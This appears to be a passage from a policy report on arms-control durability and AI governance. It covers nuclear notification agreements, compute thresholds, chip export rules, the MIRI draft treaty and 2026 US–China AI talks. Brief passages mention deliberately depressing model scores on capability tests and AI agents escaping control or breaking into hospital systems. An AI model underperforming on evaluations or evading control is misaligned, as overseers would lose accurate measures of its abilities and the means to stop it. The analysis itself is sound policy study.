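The coffee case shows that renegotiation can preserve cooperation through a shift in power. The statistics do not show that it usually does, because they cover which clauses states choose, not how long their agreements last. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, reasons that uncertainty often leads states to break agreements, so agreements designed for uncertainty should be broken less often. This inference is plausible, but she did not test it by following the agreements over time. The data do support the claim that cautious states include end dates when they expect surprises. Unlike the coffee agreements, the CFE treaty has no end date, so its members could let a review fail and still have a treaty.

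Measuring survival directly would be difficult too. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko tried to do so by counting how long American agreements stayed on the official list of treaties in force. Koremenos objected that an agreement designed to end after three years has not failed when it leaves the list, especially if the parties replace it with another. A vague treaty may also stay on the list for decades because it requires little of its parties. The CFE treaty would do well by this measure because Russia remained a party for 31 years, though it did not apply the treaty for the last 16.

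A better test would compare agreements that suffered similar shocks, some with review clauses and some without, and check whether the parties kept cooperating in any form. But states are most likely to ask for a review clause when they already expect trouble. Agreements with such clauses might therefore break down more often, which would make review look useless or harmful even if it helped.

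## What lasted: the 1985 statement on nuclear war and the notification agreements

Several smaller agreements between Washington and Moscow have held up better than the CFE treaty, and both governments were still using them in 2026, after New START had expired. None of them limits the size of either country's forces. The best known is a single sentence on nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. The rest are procedures for announcing missile tests and for keeping ships and aircraft from colliding.

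### The sentence and its reaffirmations

When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). Reagan had already used these words in his 1984 State of the Union address, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026), so he gave up nothing by signing them. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Gorbachev emphasised the sentence at home and played down the quarrel over SDI, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory because he had kept SDI.

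The two leaders repeated the sentence in Washington in 1987 (excerpted in Los Angeles Times, *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, 1987) and in Moscow in 1988. Biden and Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States jointly adopted it in January 2022 (China Daily, *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2022). By the time Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin repeated it in November 2026, the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia had rearmed, and China was building up its arsenal.

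In the same paragraph of the 1985 statement, Reagan and Gorbachev also promised that their countries would "not seek to achieve military superiority", but later leaders left this promise out in 2021, 2022 and 2026. It would have restrained any country that saw a chance to get ahead, whereas all of them could keep saying that a nuclear war would be a disaster. The comparison is imperfect because Reagan and Gorbachev never defined superiority and were already arguing about whether SDI was an attempt to gain it.

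The English and Russian versions of the sentence also differ slightly. In the Russian text of 2022, published by TASS, nuclear war must never be "unleashed", where the English has "fought". The Supreme Soviet used the same verb as the 2022 Russian text in a 1985 resolution, according to a translation held by DTIC, a US defence archive. A country that fires back after a nuclear attack is fighting a nuclear war without having unleashed it. There is little sign that either government minded the difference, perhaps because neither has had to apply the sentence to a particular decision.

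### The Shenzhen declaration of 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains the full text of their declaration, which has four points. Three concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated the 1985 sentence and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They also committed to "maintaining strategic stability", which they did not define.

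They set no date for the dialogue and agreed on no limits or inspections. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that they also laid out no steps for managing nuclear risks. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers, but the declaration does not mention it.

The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) had listed modest outcomes to hope for, including commitments to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons and the start of US–Chinese talks on announcing missile tests. The leaders adopted neither. Daryl Kimball, writing in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". He notes that the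 2022 statement also included the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and that the same five powers have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. The three governments could agree on a sentence about nuclear war, but their views on numbers of weapons still depended on how many each had.

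### Whether the sentence changed anything

Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the five-power statement of 2022, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Russia has continued to use nuclear rhetoric in connection with the war. Neither the invasion nor the threats contradict the sentence, which concerns only nuclear war. Like the 1990 definition, it leaves governments free to threaten nuclear use. It also allows them to build more warheads. A government can clearly break the promise only by fighting a nuclear war, which fear of retaliation already gives it good reason to avoid.

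The Congressional Research Service (2021) reports that some experts thought a US–Russian reaffirmation of the sentence might help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by making them seem less valuable. There is better evidence that the sentence gave negotiators a shared reason for practical steps. In Geneva the two leaders also ordered a study of nuclear risk reduction centres, and in 1987 their governments agreed to set them up. In 1988, negotiators put the sentence into the preamble of an agreement on announcing missile launches. But both ideas were older than the joint statement. Reagan had proposed launch announcements in 1982, and a congressional group had called for crisis centres in 1983.

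The sentence probably lasted because it requires so little. It passes the first test of durability and nearly passes the second, but nobody has shown that it passes the third.

### What the parties must report

The procedures require more of the two governments, though still not much. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) trace the history of these procedures in *Mitigating Miscalculation*. The earliest of the main ones, the Incidents at Sea agreement, grew out of dangerous encounters at sea. In the 1960s Soviet and American ships jostled each other, and Soviet crews shone lights at the bridges of other vessels. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying very low over the American aircraft carrier *Essex* off Norway. The two navies negotiated the agreement between October 1971 and May 1972. It bans certain manoeuvres, gives crews a set of signals for dangerous situations, and requires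 public warnings three to five days before any activity that could endanger ships or aircraft. The warnings need not reveal that the hazard is a missile.

The agreement of 31 May 1988 replaced earlier rules on missile launches that had left gaps. A 1971 agreement, for example, applied only to launches that would leave a country's own territory in the direction of the other side. The new rules, set out in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, require each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will come down. It is valid for four days from the planned date, so a short delay requires no new message.

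The notifying side has to disclose very little. For a launch from a submarine, it only has to name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. It also decides how large an impact area to declare. The agreement has no end date, but either party can end it with 12 months' written notice.

These notices travel between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Translators and other specialists staff the centres, which operate around the clock. The centres have also been useful outside missile tests. On 11 September 2001, American officials used them to reassure the Kremlin that the US defensive posture was not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

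| Measure | What the parties do | Notice required | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Avoid dangerous manoeuvres and warn of hazards | 3 to 5 days for hazards | In force |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | Pass on notices required by other agreements | None of their own | Operating |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Announce every long-range ballistic missile launch | At least 24 hours | In force |
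| Exercise notification agreement, 1989 | Announce one major exercise with heavy bombers a year | At least 14 days | In force |
| Joint early-warning data centre, 2000 | Share data on launches that either side detects | Continuous exchange | Never opened |

Both governments say the two notification agreements have outlasted New START. The State Department describes them as "in force independent of New START", in a passage Alberque and colleagues quote. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti in March 2026 that the launch agreement was working. In June he told Izvestia that the arrangements for launches and large exercises still existed, as did the hotlines. Most compliance records are confidential, so outsiders must rely largely on such statements. But each government had many reasons to accuse the other of cheating in 2026, and neither appears to have done so over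 launch notices.

The sea agreement seems to be working equally well. It renews every three years unless one side gives notice, and Alberque and colleagues report that the two sides have met to review it every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014. They suggest that it survived partly because the navies run it themselves, at some distance from politics.

### Why these procedures might outlast limits on forces

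Launch notices help prevent false alarms, which could kill Americans and Russians whichever country has more missiles. The notices therefore stay useful to both sides when the balance of power changes, whereas a ceiling on warheads may come to suit only one. Giving notice also takes little effort, because each side just sends a short message about a test it already planned.

Cheating would also be easy to notice. Both countries have early-warning systems that would detect an unannounced missile test, and a ship's crew can see when another vessel comes too close. Neither side needs inspectors on the other's territory, whereas New START relied on inspections and data exchanges, which Russia withheld when it suspended the treaty.

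This explanation is plausible, but we cannot test it by looking only at these agreements, because they all survived. A better test is a measure that also aimed to prevent false alarms but failed.

### The data centre that never opened

In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack by American submarine missiles. The 1988 agreement could not have helped, because it covers only American and Russian launches. On 4 June 2000, the day they issued their sixteen principles of strategic stability, Clinton and Putin agreed in a memorandum to build a joint centre in Moscow where both countries would share data from their early-warning systems. The memorandum, printed with the Clinton administration's *Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability* (2000), was meant to reduce the consequences of a false warning and prevent anyone from launching missiles because of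 one.

The centre would have operated day and night with 16 Americans and 19 Russians, plus 62 Russian support staff. It would first have covered the two countries' long-range missiles, then expanded in stages to include shorter-range missiles and some launches by other countries. Talks on carrying out the plan stalled in 2001. The two sides disagreed over funding, taxes and legal liability, and the new Bush administration cared more about missile defence. Talks resumed under Barack Obama but made little progress, and the two governments dropped the project after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

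The centre's main benefit, fewer false alarms, did not depend on who was ahead. But it was much more expensive than a daily message, and cheating would have been harder to detect. If American satellites picked up a launch that Russian ones missed, Russia would have had no easy way of knowing whether the Americans had withheld the data. So the centre's failure fits the explanation fairly well.

A second agreement, signed in December 2000, fits less well. It mostly required launch notices like those of 1988, extended to space rockets and shorter-range missiles, with a follow-up message within 48 hours of each launch. These would have taken little effort and been mostly easy to check. But the agreement also called for sharing satellite data at the new centre, and Russia refused to implement it while American missile defence plans in Europe went ahead. Because the two governments had put the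 simple notices in the same agreement as the ambitious data-sharing project, the bitter dispute over missile defence blocked both.

By May 1988, both sides had put very similar rules on launch notices into the draft of START, and in the middle of that month the United States proposed separating them from the treaty, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). They signed the separate agreement about two weeks later. In 1983 the Soviet Union had refused to consider such measures apart from a final treaty. If it had kept to that position, the notices would have had to wait for START I and might have expired with it, as the treaty's more demanding rules on sharing missile flight data did in December 2009.

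Notices that take little effort also need a clear obligation on both sides. For years Russia voluntarily announced additional missile tests and satellite launches, but it stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others did not do the same, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*. The binding 1988 agreement continued to operate.

China's position suggests that giving notice is riskier for some countries than for others. Beijing has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, but it has resisted one with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. A country with a smaller and more secretive force may have more to lose by saying when and where it will test. The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could meet the same objection if reporting an accident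 revealed what a laboratory was building. China did notify the United States before missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, but without an agreement it can stop at any time, as Russia did in 2008.

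## Training-compute thresholds: exact definitions applied to AI

Launch notices lasted partly because they left each country free to build what it liked, but a rule that restricts only some AI systems needs a threshold. Governments have set that threshold in training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is the most exact quantity yet written into AI rules. Like the ABM Treaty's limit on radar power, it replaces an argument about danger with a number engineers can calculate.

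### What the number measures

The total number of operations depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they work and how long they run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, on realistic but optimistic assumptions. At that rate, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in just under four months.

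Compute appeals to regulators because it is an objective, quantifiable measure that lets them step in early, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). A developer can estimate a training run's compute before starting it, but nobody can confidently predict what the finished model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit models by their capabilities but settle for compute because it is available.

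Even this number needs rules about which operations count. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the main training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular tasks. The total passes 10²⁶ only if fine-tuning counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the 2023 US executive order didn't specify whether it did. The European Union's AI Act is clearer. Its threshold covers cumulative computation, and a recital includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a computer. But the recital's list does not mention the computation used to train the larger model that may have produced that data.

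### The American order and the EU AI Act

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered companies that rented out computing clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second with network connections above 100 gigabits per second. The definition was exact enough, but it rested on one president's authority, and Donald Trump revoked the order after he returned to office in January 2025.

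The EU's threshold is still in force. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold without going through the full legislative process, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act contains no formula for automatic updates. Neither regime has set up an independent technical way to check the compute developers report.

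*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports estimates that, by April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and two with more than 10²⁶. As chips improve and budgets grow, more developers exceed a fixed threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. This is one reason to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

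Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation. Whether it should go up or down therefore depends on its purpose. A regulator who wants to watch the few largest projects has to keep raising it, while one who wants to catch every model above some level of danger has to keep lowering it. The figure 10²⁵ doesn't show which purpose the law has, so two governments could agree to the same number for different purposes.

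### Chip limits and the chips designed to avoid them

American export controls use a related measure, the speed of the hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores each chip by its "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit values, so it scores 15,824.

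In October 2022 the bureau restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections, which fell just outside the definition. A year later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau rewrote the rule to cover chips below the old limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily).

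The new rule dropped the connection-speed test (National Law Review, 2023) and restricted any chip scoring 4,800 or more. The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

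A chip that scores 2,000 and has an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, which puts it in the most tightly controlled class. With the same score, a 500-square-millimetre chip has a density of 4 and falls in a second, less restricted class. At 1,000 square millimetres the density is 2, and neither class covers the chip. A designer can still avoid the rule, but only by spreading the same performance over a much larger and more expensive chip.

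The next big change loosened the controls. On 13 January 2026 the bureau announced that it would consider applications to sell China chips scoring below 21,000, provided their memory bandwidth was under 6,500 gigabytes per second. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that sellers must have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and that the presumption of refusal still applies to re-exports from other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", though the H200 itself had not changed.

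These limits all applied to shipped chips, so a Chinese company could still rent computing power abroad. In November 2026, as Trump set off to meet Xi, the bureau issued a rule on renting too. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to a combined score of more than 12 million, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a company renting slightly less than the limit could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about five months.

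Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced models, the learned numbers that make a model work. The bureau could make each of these revisions alone, whereas the United States and Russia took four years to agree on the missile speeds that would separate theatre from strategic missile defences, and their agreements never entered into force.

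### How a fixed threshold ages

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year, a capability that first needed *C* operations needs *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If *g* is 3, a capability that first needed 10²⁶ operations needs about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years. If *g* is 6, it needs about 4.6 × 10²³.

| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
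|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

Every row has a published estimate. The lowest comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds training data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about three per year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after dividing out the fall in hardware prices.

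The figure of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. Using families of models trained by the same recipe, they estimated how much capability rises with compute alone, and they attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data. Only three families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, had enough data, and the estimate depends heavily on which one is used. LLaMA 2 implies a gain of 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20. The full range is 1 to 50. When they instead followed the models with the best methods at each date, the central estimate rose to nine.

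The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It considers only models that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The median trend was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 60×. It forecasts about 20× over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. Catch-up progress matters most for a threshold because it affects how soon a developer with modest resources can match what the leaders have already built.

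In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who also led the benchmark study, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and they may tune models to do well on tests. The gains may also depend on scale. In one experiment he describes, the transformer design behind today's language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains shrink for smaller training runs, the compute needed for a capability should fall more slowly as it gets lower, and the bottom rows of the table exaggerate the decline.

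Even so, a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability would probably be out of date within two or three years. It would last as long as arms control treaties have only at rates near the bottom of the range. The 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, set a limit of 150 kilotons, which is the same explosive power now as it was then.

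A model trained with less compute can also be the better one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset, as on the later post-training stage. New methods then made post-training much more productive. By Epoch's rough illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could now match the old results with $20 million of pre-training instead of $200 million.

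Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline and stressed that it was counting only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose, because the new methods needed many experiments. A threshold that counts only the final run misses those experiments.

### Computation spent running a model

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it do more computation on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order attaches any obligation to inference, the running of a trained model. Two countries could use identical models, both under the threshold, and the one with more chips could run its model for longer or run many more copies.

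Chip limits cover more than training-compute thresholds do, since the same hardware can train models and run them. But they restrict harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop large training runs before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

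### Capability tests as an alternative

A more direct approach would be to test what a model can do and restrict it if it passes some level. Better algorithms could not make the test outdated, since it would measure their results. But the developer has to train the model before testing it, which is too late for an agreement meant to prevent a capability from existing.

Tests also become outdated. Ho and colleagues report that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Scores also depend on the instructions, software tools and amount of computation that testers give a model. A government that wanted its models to stay unrestricted would have an incentive to make them score badly on the agreed test. Companies currently have the opposite incentive, which is why critics worry about models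 that score well on benchmarks but disappoint in practice.

A combined index like the one Ho and colleagues built lasts longer than any single test because its users can add harder tests as the old ones become too easy. But someone still has to choose the tests, and rivals with different strengths would have reason to argue over the mix, much as Washington and Moscow argued over whether heavy missiles or missile defences were the real danger. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

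Ho and colleagues also tried using the index to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which a stability agreement might treat as a warning. In simulations, the index usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which nothing had changed. That rate may be tolerable if an alarm leads to a meeting, but not if it allows one side to suspend its obligations.

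### The MIRI draft agreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set no compute threshold. The other four would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and two of those proposals would also limit the speed of computing clusters. If efficiency tripled every year, it would make up the thousandfold difference between the strictest and loosest limits in a little over six years.

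The strictest proposal is the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, who think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Several models already exceeded that limit in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody can recall released models, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed before the agreement.

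Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Below 10²², nobody needs permission. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't reduce the total by switching to simpler arithmetic.

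Hardware limits make the training limits harder to evade. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. Someone cheating with 16 unmonitored H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues recognize that these thresholds would become outdated. If training became three times more efficient each year, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters to prevent the same capability. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Eventually, it would have to cover ordinary home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, which is its most intrusive provision and probably the hardest to verify. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute required. They cite an estimate that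 the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

The MIRI team's later estimate of efficiency gains makes the research ban even more important to the draft. If the ban failed and the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 could be trained below the 10²² threshold, where nobody needs permission, after about five and a half years. If it fell 20-fold each year, that would take two years.

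Under the draft, the head of a technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto, so either could restore the old limits by withholding approval.

When reviews of the CFE treaty failed, its limits stayed where they were. A compute threshold would also stay the same after a failed review, but models trained just under it would grow more capable, so each failure would loosen the agreement in practice. The approval rule offsets some of this, since either inspector could refuse a worrying run between 10²² and 10²⁴. It doesn't help below 10²², where efficiency gains would eventually bring the capabilities the agreement was meant to prevent.

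### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds give them a smaller role than the MIRI draft does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers them most useful as an initial way to pick out models that need closer evaluation. The EU's threshold works roughly this way, since crossing it leads to an assessment rather than a ban. People who make this argument usually add that regulators must be able to revise the number quickly.

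This defence answers much of the criticism. False alarms are tolerable in a filter, since the developer of a harmless model loses only the time and money that an evaluation takes. A filter also works for cases like GPT-5, as long as the threshold is well below the largest training runs. But nobody evaluates a model that the filter misses, so the threshold should be low and usually move down. A lower threshold covers more developers, and some of them will complain that their models are ordinary. The second stage also needs capability tests, which have their own weaknesses.

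These problems are manageable within one jurisdiction. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and the American bureau has rewritten its chip limits whenever policy or technology changed. Two rival powers would have to agree on each revision, and the side getting more out of less compute would have good reason to delay. They could instead write a schedule into the agreement that lowered the limit every year unless both sides voted to stop it. But they would have to choose the rate at the start, and after three years a schedule based on a tenfold annual gain would set a limit 37 times lower than one based on a threefold annual gain.

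## US–China wording on stability and AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have not agreed on any numbers for AI, so they have none to revise. By late November 2026, they had a phrase describing their overall relationship, a series of talks on AI, and plans for a channel to report AI accidents. In 2024, their leaders agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. According to an American official, they agreed in 2026 that humans should also take part in other major military decisions. Nearly all of this wording is flexible, and the two governments explained the phrase about their relationship differently from the start.

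### Human control over nuclear weapons

Under President Biden, the US and Chinese governments recognised the need for official talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The officials never met again, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*.

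In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, but officials of the new administration returned to the idea of human control in 2026.

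The Lima principle covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that lead up to it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning might rely on software that interprets radar data, estimates the size of the attack and recommends a reply. This would still satisfy the principle as long as the president gave the order. But because the principle requires so little, a shift in relative capability gives neither side much reason to drop it. The 1985 sentence on nuclear war has probably lasted for the same reason.

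### One phrase with two explanations

The broader phrase came from the Beijing summit of May 2026. Cao (2026), in *New vision set out for bilateral engagement*, describes "a constructive bilateral relationship of strategic stability" as a vision that Xi and Trump agreed on 14 May. The White House confirmed the phrase on 17 May in its summit *Fact Sheet* (2026) and added that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity", but did not explain any of these terms. The document mostly lists economic gains, such as 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and calls two new boards, for trade and investment, the cornerstone of the agreement. It does not mention AI or Taiwan.

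Beijing explained the phrase at much greater length. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two accounts. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said stability meant keeping competition within "proper limits", managing differences, respecting China's "core interests" and path of development, and honouring the three joint communiqués on which US–China relations rest. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

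In August, Liu Haixing, head of the Chinese Communist Party's international department, described the idea in four parts: cooperation should anchor the relationship, competition should stay within bounds, the two sides should manage their differences, and they should avoid conflict and confrontation so that peace lasts (Global Times, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, 2026).

None of the four parts is specifically about nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), the phrase has as much to do with politics and economics as with the military balance. The 1990 US–Soviet definition was also vague, but it at least concerned the properties of weapons.

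If Washington sold Taiwan a large number of anti-ship missiles, the sale would affect strategic stability in the narrow nuclear sense only if it gave one side more reason to launch a nuclear first strike. By Wang's account, the sale would damage stability directly because Taiwan is one of China's core interests. Under the American text, the effect on stability is unclear because either government could call the sale fair or unfair.

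The American wording has also changed. In September the White House described the relationship as based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in a second fact sheet (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "Respect" was new on the American side, and Chinese officials ask for respect when they talk about core interests. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". Nobody in Washington has explained these changes. They may reflect bargaining, or speechwriters may not have treated the words as a fixed formula. A reader in Beijing who assumed the wording was fixed could interpret the September text as a concession and the November speech as a retreat.

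### Artificial intelligence and super intelligence

The AI commitments developed separately from the phrase about the relationship. The first fact sheet didn't mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already said that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors.

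According to a Chinese commerce ministry account published in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session of the AI dialogue during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September. The two lead their countries' trade negotiations and set up the dialogue as part of them. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the session planned for November as the inaugural one, but the White House referred only to the "next exchange", which fits the Chinese account.

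After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and said they would also set up a channel for incidents. The White House named the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue, and reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake.

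China's foreign ministry did not confirm that Xi had agreed to the new term. It said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and its own announcements kept using the term "artificial intelligence".

For now this is a difference of labels, because the Trump administration applies "super intelligence" to AI in general. But the term usually means a system far more capable than people, which an ordinary chatbot is not. The White House text provides for a channel for "SI incidents". Under Trump's usage, these would include a present-day AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers. A later administration that wanted to report less could argue that the agent was not superintelligent. That argument would not work under the Chinese text, which refers to AI incidents. The 1985 dispute over the ABM Treaty was similarly about whether a definition covered only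 the technology of the day or everything that performed the same function.

### What the incident channel would carry

InfoCom, a Greek technology magazine, noted that in September neither government set a starting date for the channel, defined which incidents would justify using it, or listed the information they would share. Bessent said future talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber or biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

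Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

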